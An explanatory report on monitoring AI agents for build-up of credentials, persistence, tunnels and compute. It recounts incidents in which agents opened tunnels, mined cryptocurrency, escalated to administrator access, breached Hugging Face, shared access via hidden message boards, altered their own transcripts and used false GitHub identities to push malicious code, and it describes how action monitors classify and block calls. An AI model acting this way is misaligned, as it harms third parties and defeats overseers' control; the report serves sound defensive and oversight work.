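# Monitoring AI agents for the build-up of access and resources that could enable later harm

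## What it means for an agent to accumulate latent capability

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line, a web browser or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). Someone states a goal in ordinary language, the model makes a plan, and the software around it carries out the plan and returns the results to the model, which adjusts the plan. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes "language agents" in similar terms. Companies use AI agents to write software, maintain servers and handle routine office work.

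An agent needs access to do its work, such as a login to repair a database, and if its permissions are broad enough, it can create further access for itself along the way. Most of this is routine, but over days or weeks an agent can collect passwords, standing access, outside connections and spare computing power through steps that each look harmless, and end up able to do serious damage. Monitoring for build-up is meant to detect this before the damage happens.

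A *holding* is any access or resource that an agent currently has. The agent's *latent capability* is what it could do with its holdings, whether or not it has used them. Some holdings come with the agent's assigned task. As *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) points out, people who let an agent call a tool also give it the privileges behind that tool. The agent acquires other holdings as it works. The usual standard for both kinds is the principle of least privilege, an old computer security rule that a user or program should get only the authority its task requires.

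### Four kinds of holding

A *credential* is a password, key or token that proves identity to a system and so gives access. A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, often with an expiry date. An agent can do hardly any useful task without a credential, but a credential usually gives more access than the task needs. While it remains valid, the agent can use it to reach everything the account behind it is allowed to reach. If that account can read a store of other passwords, the agent can use one credential to obtain more.

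A *persistence mechanism* is anything that keeps a program running or access open after a session (one run of the agent from start to finish) ends. Scheduled jobs and extra accounts are the common cases. Administrators routinely use them for nightly backups and restarting crashed services. The same mechanisms later allow activity when nobody has started the agent, and an extra account may still work after the original is closed.

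Many organisations run agents in a restricted environment that blocks most traffic to and from the internet. An *outside connection* crosses that boundary. The typical example is a *tunnel*, which carries traffic between the environment and an outside machine. Engineers open tunnels for remote support or to test a service from outside. While a tunnel is open, data can leave and instructions can come in through it.

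*Computing power* covers machines, processor time and the cloud credit that buys them. Agents need it to run tests and large calculations. Spare machines can also run other programs, including more copies of an AI model, as long as someone pays for them.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) contains the nearest published parallel to this list. It sorts the ways a tool can exceed its task into five types: authority escalation, scope expansion, temporal persistence, safety bypass and data over-exposure. Temporal persistence corresponds to persistence mechanisms, and authority escalation overlaps with credentials. None of the five types corresponds to spare computing power, probably because the study covers which tool an agent picks, not what the agent still has afterwards.

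### A week of maintenance, told twice

An action is a momentary event that a log can record. The state it leaves behind lasts until something changes it. For example, creating an access token takes a second, but the token may then work for a year.

An invented example shows how far the two can come apart. A company gives a maintenance agent one week to move its old backups to new storage and to check that the company could still restore its systems from them. The log of notable actions looks like this:

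| Day | Action | Reason at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Creates an access token for the backup storage, valid for a year | The standard token expired after an hour, halfway through a long copy |
| Tuesday | Sets up a scheduled job that runs every night | Copies sometimes stall overnight, and the job restarts them |
| Wednesday | Opens a connection from the internal network to an outside machine | The storage supplier's support staff need to see live error reports |
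| Friday | Rents a large cloud machine | The restore test needs more memory than the company's own servers have |

A reviewer who met these steps one at a time would probably let each of them pass. By Friday evening the backups have moved, the restore test has worked and the task is over. On Saturday morning the agent holds the following:

| Holding | Kind | What it reaches | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
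| Token | Credential | Every backup, including payroll and customer records | In about a year |
| Nightly job | Persistence mechanism | Whatever the agent's account may do | No end date |
| Open connection | Outside connection | A machine that the company does not run | When someone closes it |
| Rented machine | Computing power | Large memory, at the company's expense | When someone switches it off |

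The task no longer needs any of these. Together, they mean that a program runs inside the company every night, without anyone starting the agent, and could read all the company's backups and send them to an outside machine. A large computer is also idle and available to process them. The program has not done this, and no single line in the log shows that it could.

Part of the reason is that holdings combine. Monday's token matters more once Wednesday's connection exists, so what a holding adds depends on what is already there (researchers have tried to put this into numbers with *empowerment*, a measure in bits of how much an agent's actions determine the future state of its environment). The other part is less obvious. Nobody switched the rented machine off, and an omission leaves no entry in a log. The bookkeeping runs:

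holdings now = holdings at the start + holdings gained − holdings that someone revoked or that expired

A complete log of the agent's actions records what the agent gains, but it contains little information about permissions granted before the log began or tokens that expired on their own. A list of the agent's holdings does not show why the agent has them or whether it has ever used them.

In AI research, "latent capability" can also mean a skill that a model has but does not show. A model might hide a skill by deliberately doing badly in tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging, and testers have trouble ruling this out. OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety report published with the model) that if the model sandbagged covertly "we would likely be unable to catch it", as the AI news publication Transformer reported in September 2026. An access token is easier to detect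 because some system has a record of it, and an administrator can find that record without knowing anything about the inside of the model.

An agent's skill still affects what it can do with its holdings. If the company replaces the model behind its maintenance agent with a stronger one, the agent's latent capability goes up even if its four holdings stay the same.

### Why an agent might gather more than its task needs

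The best-known argument is that access is useful for almost any objective. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) holds that power is "extremely useful to accomplishing objectives", almost by definition, and suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. An agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to an outcome it prefers. This is true for a very wide range of objectives, so an agent that plans ahead has some reason to gain and keep power almost whatever its objective is. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. The forms of power-seeking Carlsmith lists include seeking money, additional computing resources, backup copies and unauthorised channels of influence.

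Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an AI system that runs an electrical grid. A flaw in its objectives causes it to send electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms, which may do real but limited harm. The system would be far more dangerous if it also broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted being taken off the grid.

In a later essay, Carlsmith acknowledges that he left the idea too vague. Whether an agent seeks power depends on how its best power-seeking option compares with its best alternative, given the chance of failure, whatever the agent objects to doing along the way, and the time available, so having some incentive to seek power is not enough. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no use for extra computers because it could not get them in time, but a maintenance agent that runs for months does not have that time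 limit.

Another explanation doesn't require the agent to reason about power. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If the score depends only on the finished task, an agent is rewarded for obtaining a broad token that prevents one failure, and it isn't penalised for leaving the token active afterwards. Carlsmith's 2021 report describes an early case, in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The score depended only on who saw whom, yet the hiders learned to lock blocks in place to keep the seekers out. The seekers then learned to get in by moving a ramp, and the hiders learned to lock the ramp away first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that a training run had reinforced out-of-bounds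 probing, and that some agents then pursued access and credentials as broadly useful.

Some agents also take more privilege than they need on ordinary tasks. Yang and colleagues gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could do the job. The low-privilege tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent took a stronger tool while a sufficient weaker one was still untried. Six of the models did this in more than 30% of tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Over-privileged choices were much more common after errors. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 tasks, but moved to one in 13 tasks after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. For both GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6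 Sonnet, which were fairly careful overall, the most frequent of the five types of over-privilege was temporal persistence, meaning access that lasts.

Agents may select over-privileged tools partly out of ignorance. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) observes that an agent cannot prefer the tool with the least authority if it does not know which has the most. The paper found that privilege labels were more effective when combined with an explicit instruction to keep to least privilege, but warns that after a failure an agent may ignore the label and prioritize finishing the task. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of over-privilege under ordinary conditions with no attacker, suggests that how models interpret requests also contributes. When asked to deal with several items, models tend to choose a tool that covers many at once, even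 when using a narrow tool repeatedly would do.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic workplace tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut that most versions of the task prohibited. Several shortcuts gave the model extra resources or access, such as hidden notes for future sessions or the use of a more privileged account. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. Blocking the official route raised the count from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210, but telling the models that the stakes were critical had no effect. In most cases the model had tried the official route first. The study found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests, and the results look more like models trying hard to finish the task than models seeking power.

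Developers have reported the same tendency in their own products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the model tends to go beyond what the user intended more than GPT-5.5 does, though at low absolute rates. A June 26 version of the card, which Hyrax (2026) quotes, attributes this to "overeagerness to complete the task" and to treating actions as allowed unless clearly prohibited. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could become "overly agentic" and take risky actions without asking first, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive or misaligned actions, including excessive access, so the tendency does not necessarily grow with each release.

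### Thorstad's objection, and what survives it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the argument from instrumental convergence proves much less than its users suppose. Thorstad separates three increasingly strong claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents reach a wide range of goals, that many agents will in fact pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The first claim does not establish the second, let alone the third. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but other things matter too, so Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught.

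Several researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, defines the power an agent has in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R is a reward function, which scores every state, and E takes the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. V\*(*s*) is the total score that the best course of action collects from *s* onwards, with later scores counting for less at a rate set by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the credit for being in *s*, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues proved that if the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power as the second under most ways of reshuffling the scores among states. They also proved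 that moving towards the larger set of futures tends to be the best choice. Shutdown leaves only one future, so avoiding it is the best choice under most reward functions.

Holdings fit this definition rather well. An agent with a working token can usually do everything it could do without one, since it can leave the token unused, and it can also do some things it otherwise couldn't.

Thorstad accepts the proofs but disputes what people conclude from them. The proofs concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The further claim, that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense, is a conjecture for which Turner and colleagues give little argument. Thorstad also tests the counting argument by imagining that the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which an agent can only do things like count sheep. By the same counting, most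 agents should enter Dreamland and stay there. If they would, the danger is easy to remedy. If a sensible agent would instead notice that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

Another problem with the reshuffling is that the swapped values are not the agent's own. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 is not in danger of robbing her just because swapping those values would favour it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, who choose what to reward and can be expected to use some judgement.

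This is a convincing criticism of the theorems as proof of coming catastrophe. It weakens much less the modest claim that agents will sometimes pick up more access than they need, which is the claim that matters for spare tokens and idle machines. Thorstad finds it unsurprising that artificial agents would seek power, if that only means a better position to reach their goals. Tarsney, who uses a more general model of rational choice, also sees "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals. The prediction is more precise for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, but a maintenance agent is nowhere near that. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect some accumulation, but almost no basis for estimating how much.

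Thorstad also discusses an agent, trained to open chests with keys, that learned to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that this was a very simple system, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. That is partly fair, but the models that Yang and colleagues tested were also language models, and being able to explain a mistake did not reliably stop them from choosing the stronger tool after a couple of errors.

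### Why the motive can wait

Monitors can look for build-up without settling which of these explanations is right. The maintenance agent may have left its token active through an oversight, through a habit from training or as part of a plan, but the token gives access to the same backups in each case. Carlsmith's later essay distinguishes *motivation control*, which means shaping what an agent is trying to do, from *option control*, which means shaping what it is able to do. Societies use both against crime when they teach children that stealing is wrong and also make stealing difficult. Finding and removing surplus holdings is option control, and it relies on facts that an administrator can check.

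Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made a similar choice in their experiment. Their automatic scoring is based on the state of the test environment, such as whether credits have moved out of another team's budget, rather than on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour. They state that observing a shortcut does not show why the model took it.

An agent's accumulated access may enable harm even if the agent has no harmful motive, because someone who takes control of it, for instance by planting instructions in a document that it reads, can use everything it holds. A well-behaved maintenance agent with four leftover holdings is therefore still a good target. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* includes 50 test cases built around this kind of hijacking, alongside 100 harmless requests.

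The company can revoke the token on Saturday morning without knowing why it is still there. Deciding whether to keep using the agent is harder, and the company would want to know the agent's motive first.

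## What agents gathered in recorded incidents

The maintenance agent is invented, but organisations that train and test real agents have published accounts of similar build-ups. Three accounts, from a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, from OpenAI and from the UK's AI Security Institute, are detailed enough to show what the agents held and who noticed. All three concern agents in training or in tests, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

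### Alibaba: a tunnel and diverted processors

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, an open-source agent that writes software and does other work through a command line. Part of the training was reinforcement learning on tasks in sandboxes, isolated environments where the model could run code. Each sandbox had its own rules about which parts of the network it could reach.

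Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some looked like attempts to reach machines on the internal network. Other traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining, which uses large amounts of computation to earn digital money. The team first took this for an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured network rule or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

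Staff then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs. The odd traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs for those episodes contained the steps that had caused it. In one case the agent had opened a reverse tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. A reverse tunnel starts from the inside machine and gives an outside machine a way in. The team also found that graphics processors meant for training were mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had prompted the agent to open a tunnel or mine cryptocurrency, and the tasks required neither.

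*Let It Flow* attributes both the tunnel and the mining to "instrumental side effects" of an agent using tools freely under reinforcement learning. This is plausible for the tunnel, since an agent blocked by a network rule might do better on its task with a way around it. It is less plausible for the mining, because cryptocurrency would not have raised the agent's score on a programming task. The paper's account of the episode includes no experiment to test the explanation, and it omits how many runs were affected, how much computing power was diverted and how long the tunnel stayed open. The episode is good evidence that an agent can acquire access and resources unprompted, but it does not show how often this happens.

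The training logs contained the relevant steps, but ROME's training used more than a million recorded episodes, and nobody had a reason to read those particular ones until the firewall alerts supplied the times. Because the firewall responded to traffic, it detected the agent using the access and resources it had gathered. An idle tunnel would have given the firewall much less to detect.

In response, the team sorted the unsafe behaviour in its logs into categories, built training tasks with similar temptations, and trained ROME on examples of an agent acting safely. This is what Carlsmith calls motivation control.

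### OpenAI: three months on a package server

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI has identified from its models. The break-in took about three days, but the build-up took much longer. The build-up is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August with a table of events timed to the minute.

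The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can attack flawed software. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop dangerous hacking. It relied on sandboxes with no direct internet connection to contain the agents. Because the agents needed to install software, they could download packages from an internal server running Artifactory, a commercial product. Many of the agents had the same credential for this server, and agents in earlier training runs had used the server too.

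The table below lists what the agents held and what anyone noticed at the time. Most of the middle column comes from OpenAI's later investigation.

| Date (2026) | What the agents held | What anyone noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Ordinary access to the package server, where an agent leaves a first stray file | No alert on record |
| 12–13 May | A shared message board on the server, and a Hugging Face user's token that was already public | No alert on record |
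| 26 May | Internet access, six exposed user tokens and two relays on outside machines | Around this date an internal team sees an agent using the board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Administrator access to the server, and two added administrator accounts | No alert on record that day |
| 27 June | The same | A security tool flags scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to the test and let the run continue |
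| 29 June | A lasting ability to run programs on the server | No alert on record |
| 5 July | All of the above, until staff take the server offline | After an outage, responders find an unauthorised account and signs of administrator-level control |
| 6–7 July | Package access on a rebuilt server. Three early attempts to get out fail | OpenAI reports the flaw to the server's maker, and testing resumes on 7 July |
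| 8 July | Internet access again, and a new message board | No alert on record |
| 9 July | A leaked account for outside storage, control of a machine rented by another company's customer, and server tokens valid for a year | No alert on record |
| 10 July | 14 leaked Hugging Face user tokens that allow writing as well as reading | No alert on record |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's internal credentials, private code and data, and administrator-level access to some of its systems. Also administrator access to OpenAI's server, for the second time | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
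| 16–17 July | Whatever the earlier agents left behind | Hugging Face discloses the breach. OpenAI gets in touch as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Administrator access for a third time, now for agents running on a different model, and 956 stored secrets | A security tool flags unusual identity activity at 12:03 UTC. Staff begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | 22 administrator accounts and 311 repositories, until responders remove or disable them | OpenAI connects its own agents with the breach at Hugging Face |

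### From stray notes to administrator access

In the first few weeks, the agents gathered very little that a security tool would flag as a threat. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file from a protein database and had no way to reach it. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, so it left a note on the package server that ended "upload if found!" By the next day other agents had found such notes and were adding their own. They used the credential OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation now had a way to share anything one of them found.

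The board made later discoveries more useful. According to OpenAI, the agents that reached the internet on 26 May relied partly on information from the board. An internal team noticed activity on the board and forbidden internet access at about that time, but OpenAI does not report that anyone acted on what the team saw. Six weeks later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board.

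On 26 June, agents obtained administrator access to the server and used it to create two more administrator accounts, nine minutes apart. Both were ways to keep access to the server.

The scanning alert came the next day. Responders linked the scanning to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Scanning a network is normal behaviour in a hacking test, and the staff may have seen it that way. By then the server had two administrator accounts that no person had created. OpenAI does not report whether anyone looked at the list of accounts, and the two accounts stayed for eight more days.

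This phase ended by accident when the agents' heavy use caused the server to fail late on 4 July. During the recovery, staff found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories (storage areas on the server) and software that had been added through which agents could run commands. Staff took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials.

Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this, writing that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Based on the ledger, "missed" appears to cover two different failures. No alert is recorded for 26 June. On 27 June the alert worked and people investigated within the day, but they judged the activity tolerable. More alerts would have helped with the first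 failure but probably not the second. OpenAI has since tested its monitors on the incident, extended its infrastructure monitoring and written new response rules.

### What the rebuild removed

The server that came online early on 6 July was clean. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new research work and blocked the paths it knew agents had abused. The first three attempts to reach outside addresses failed. In access and resources alone, the agents were close to where they had started in April.

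Less than 47 hours after the rebuild, an agent used a different flaw to get back on the internet. Agents built a new message board that afternoon. OpenAI points out that these agents ran on a model that had been in training while the old board and internet access existed. Revoking credentials and rebuilding the server removed what the agents held but could not change what the model had learned to try.

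Training had rewarded similar behaviour in other settings. OpenAI describes an agent assigned to publish a post with a particular update time, using an interface that had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment and gave itself full control of the machine, which was far more access than the task warranted. It then used that control to change the time and received a positive reward.

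The second round of gathering was faster than the first. On 9 July agents obtained year-long access tokens for the package server, but their attempts to turn these into administrator access failed at the time. They also found a leaked login for an account with an outside storage provider, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and kept files and credentials there until 13 July. They took control of a machine rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it to relay traffic. Modal's own platform was not compromised. Within about a day of the new board, the agents had a credential, an outside connection and computing power, all beyond their tasks and some of it on systems that OpenAI did not run.

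### The breach at Hugging Face

On the morning of 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and checked that the accounts could write to the platform. It then posted the tokens on the board, which made them available to any agent that read it. Other people had leaked the tokens, so up to this point no Hugging Face system had failed.

Agents then obtained Hugging Face's own credentials on 11 July. That afternoon an agent ran its first command on one of the company's production machines, which serve real users. OpenAI reports that agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Over the three days they ran code on 41 of the machines that serve datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and staff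 messaging system.

Most of those credentials led to others, as happens when an agent deliberately seeks more access. A user token gave access to the platform, where the agents obtained an internal credential that led to a store of further credentials. An inventory of the agents' holdings on 10 July would have listed 14 user tokens and badly understated what the agents could reach two days later.

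Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out from start to finish and had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it did not yet know whose agents they were.

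OpenAI learned this only on 20 July. While investigating one of its own alerts, it found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the agents' outside storage account and asked the company to replace them. OpenAI writes that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that Hugging Face's investigation had also found OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. The leftover credentials connected the two companies' investigations of the same incident.

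### Access that outlasted the agents

The alert that brought OpenAI to this point had little to do with Hugging Face. On 13 July, towards the end of the breach, agents had taken the package server's signing key and used it to make themselves an administrator credential. The server accepts credentials signed with this key as genuine, so anyone who has the key can issue them.

Most of the agents in the attack had stopped running by then or stopped soon after. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found key material and the code for using it, which the earlier agents had left in a part of the server that anyone could read. Without having to steal the key themselves, they issued themselves a new administrator credential, which the server accepted. Their model belongs to the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next model, but OpenAI had trained it differently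 in the later stages, which shape much of a model's behaviour.

So a holding can outlast the agent that gathered it. The latent capability of the agents of 19 July included administrator access from the moment they could read the leftover files, though nobody had granted it to them. In the bookkeeping of the maintenance example, a list of starting holdings based only on granted permissions would miss this access. A complete record of the agents' own earlier actions would not show where it came from either. Ending a run, the obvious response to a misbehaving agent, also leaves in place everything the agent stored elsewhere.

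The case also shows why revoking credentials one at a time may not be enough. OpenAI notes that because these agents could generate new administrator credentials, they did not need to keep any program of their own running on the server. A search for scheduled jobs and hidden programs could have found nothing while the agents still had access. By contrast, the agents' storage account still held copies of the two credentials that Hugging Face replaced, but these no longer gave access to anything.

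On 19 July, the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI keeps passwords and keys for this environment. These included credentials belonging to the monitoring tool, though OpenAI does not report that agents used them against the tool. At 16:48, an agent created another administrator account. Staff began to stop the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. The agents made some of their largest gains in that time.

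In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and shut down six workloads that agents had started. OpenAI's table of events gives creation times for only three administrator accounts in the whole incident, two of them created before the rebuild, so at least 19 of the 22 have no published creation date. The later reconstruction was careful and had outside help, but either it did not link every holding to the event that produced it or OpenAI did not publish the links.

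OpenAI then also had to account for the models. It reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but later found another version of the model still in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

This is a single case, and the description comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators OpenAI invited did not examine the events of 19 July.

### How many agents took part

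Those investigators were two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They estimate in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a small minority used the board.

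Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. Some agents specialised in coordination. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Others ran experiments to get results the group could use, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. Such an agent gathers information and access for a group, so comparing what it holds with what its own task requires would miss much of the activity.

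The tasks were part of the cause. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%) in any of its tests, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues saw the same pattern on a much smaller scale when they blocked the official route. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the board.

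The two investigations differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce passing answers but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check. If so, the agents broke into another company to get around a check that did not exist, and they did not need the access even to cheat. Many agents also tried to alter the transcripts of their own actions, and METR found small-scale alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

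METR's figures are the best available, but they have limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also redact what METR published, although METR states that no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. The board's records came from a server that agents had controlled on 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the records, so METR cannot rule out tampering, though it thinks tampering is unlikely.

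The three investigators could not read all of the transcripts, which numbered about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators write that they could not rule out deliberate deception, though they saw no specific case of it. The counts of agents and messages are probably accurate to within rounding, but METR's account of why the agents acted as they did deserves less confidence.

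The ledger is also an incomplete history of OpenAI's agents. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that another group of agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year to use as a message board, and that these events closely resembled the run-up to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Incidents are published only if somebody notices and discloses them, and quiet accumulation is the kind least likely to be noticed or disclosed.

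### The AI Security Institute: accounts in false names

On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed an incident of its own, and OpenAI disclosed two more. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) counted at least four such disclosures within a month, involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. Like OpenAI, AISI had switched off the developers' filters, but unlike OpenAI, it had deliberately given the agents internet access. No agent broke out of its sandbox. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol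 took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent created several false identities on GitHub to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but it adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on someone being alert.

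An account in a false name is an unusual credential, because it gives access to a public website that anyone may join and is useful for persuading other people to trust it. It also exists outside the organisation that runs the agent, so a list of every key and account on AISI's own systems would not have included it.

The agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it had created, and later agents found and used them. This is the second published case of one agent's holdings passing to another. It involved a different organisation and a different company's model from the earlier case, and this time the agent that left the holdings intended the transfer. The 10 runs were not independent, because some agents started with what an earlier one had left, so 10 in 122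 is not the rate to expect from agents that never encounter what others have left.

AISI cannot say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the setting was fictional. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. In other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went outside the exercise, so the error explains only part of the behaviour. Nobody had told the agent not to use the internet in this way.

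On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about unusual data transfers out of one of its testing systems. The staff running the exercise began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, soon found the malicious code proposal, and stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI's responders took more than five hours to deal with the 19 July alert and let the run continue after the 27 June alert. But AISI's alert came three days after the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and it came from general security monitoring that had not been set up to follow the exercise. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions in real time during an evaluation.

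## Judging each action as it happens

*Action-level monitoring* classifies each step an agent takes, or the reasoning just before it, as allowed or suspicious. One form can block an action before it takes effect. This form is already used in commercial coding agents, and AISI is now adding it to its evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described how their version works and how often it makes mistakes.

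Both companies built it to do a job that people were doing badly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### From tool call to verdict

An agent uses a tool by making a tool call, which names the tool and supplies its arguments, such as the exact command to run. The monitor receives the call and some context. In Claude Code's auto mode, which uses such a monitor, the context consists of the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations and the tools' results.

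Fixed rules allow calls that only read or search to run without review, along with changes to files inside the user's project, which the user can inspect later. Other calls, such as commands and web requests, go to a second model that Anthropic calls the classifier. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". Calls that pass run at once. For the rest, the classifier reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

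The classifier's instructions include more than twenty block rules, several of which cover ways an agent could build up access. The classifier should block an agent that installs a persistence mechanism such as a scheduled job, searches credential stores for credentials that work, or changes its own permissions. Routine actions such as standard logins are exempt. The classifier also checks what the user authorised, and anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent got a login error partway through a task and began to search configuration files for other tokens. The classifier should block this because those tokens may belong to a different task.

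A monitor can allow a call, block it, refer it to a person, or just record it for later review. In auto mode, the agent continues its session after a block, with the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the software stops the agent and refers the matter to a person, or shuts the agent down if no one is available.

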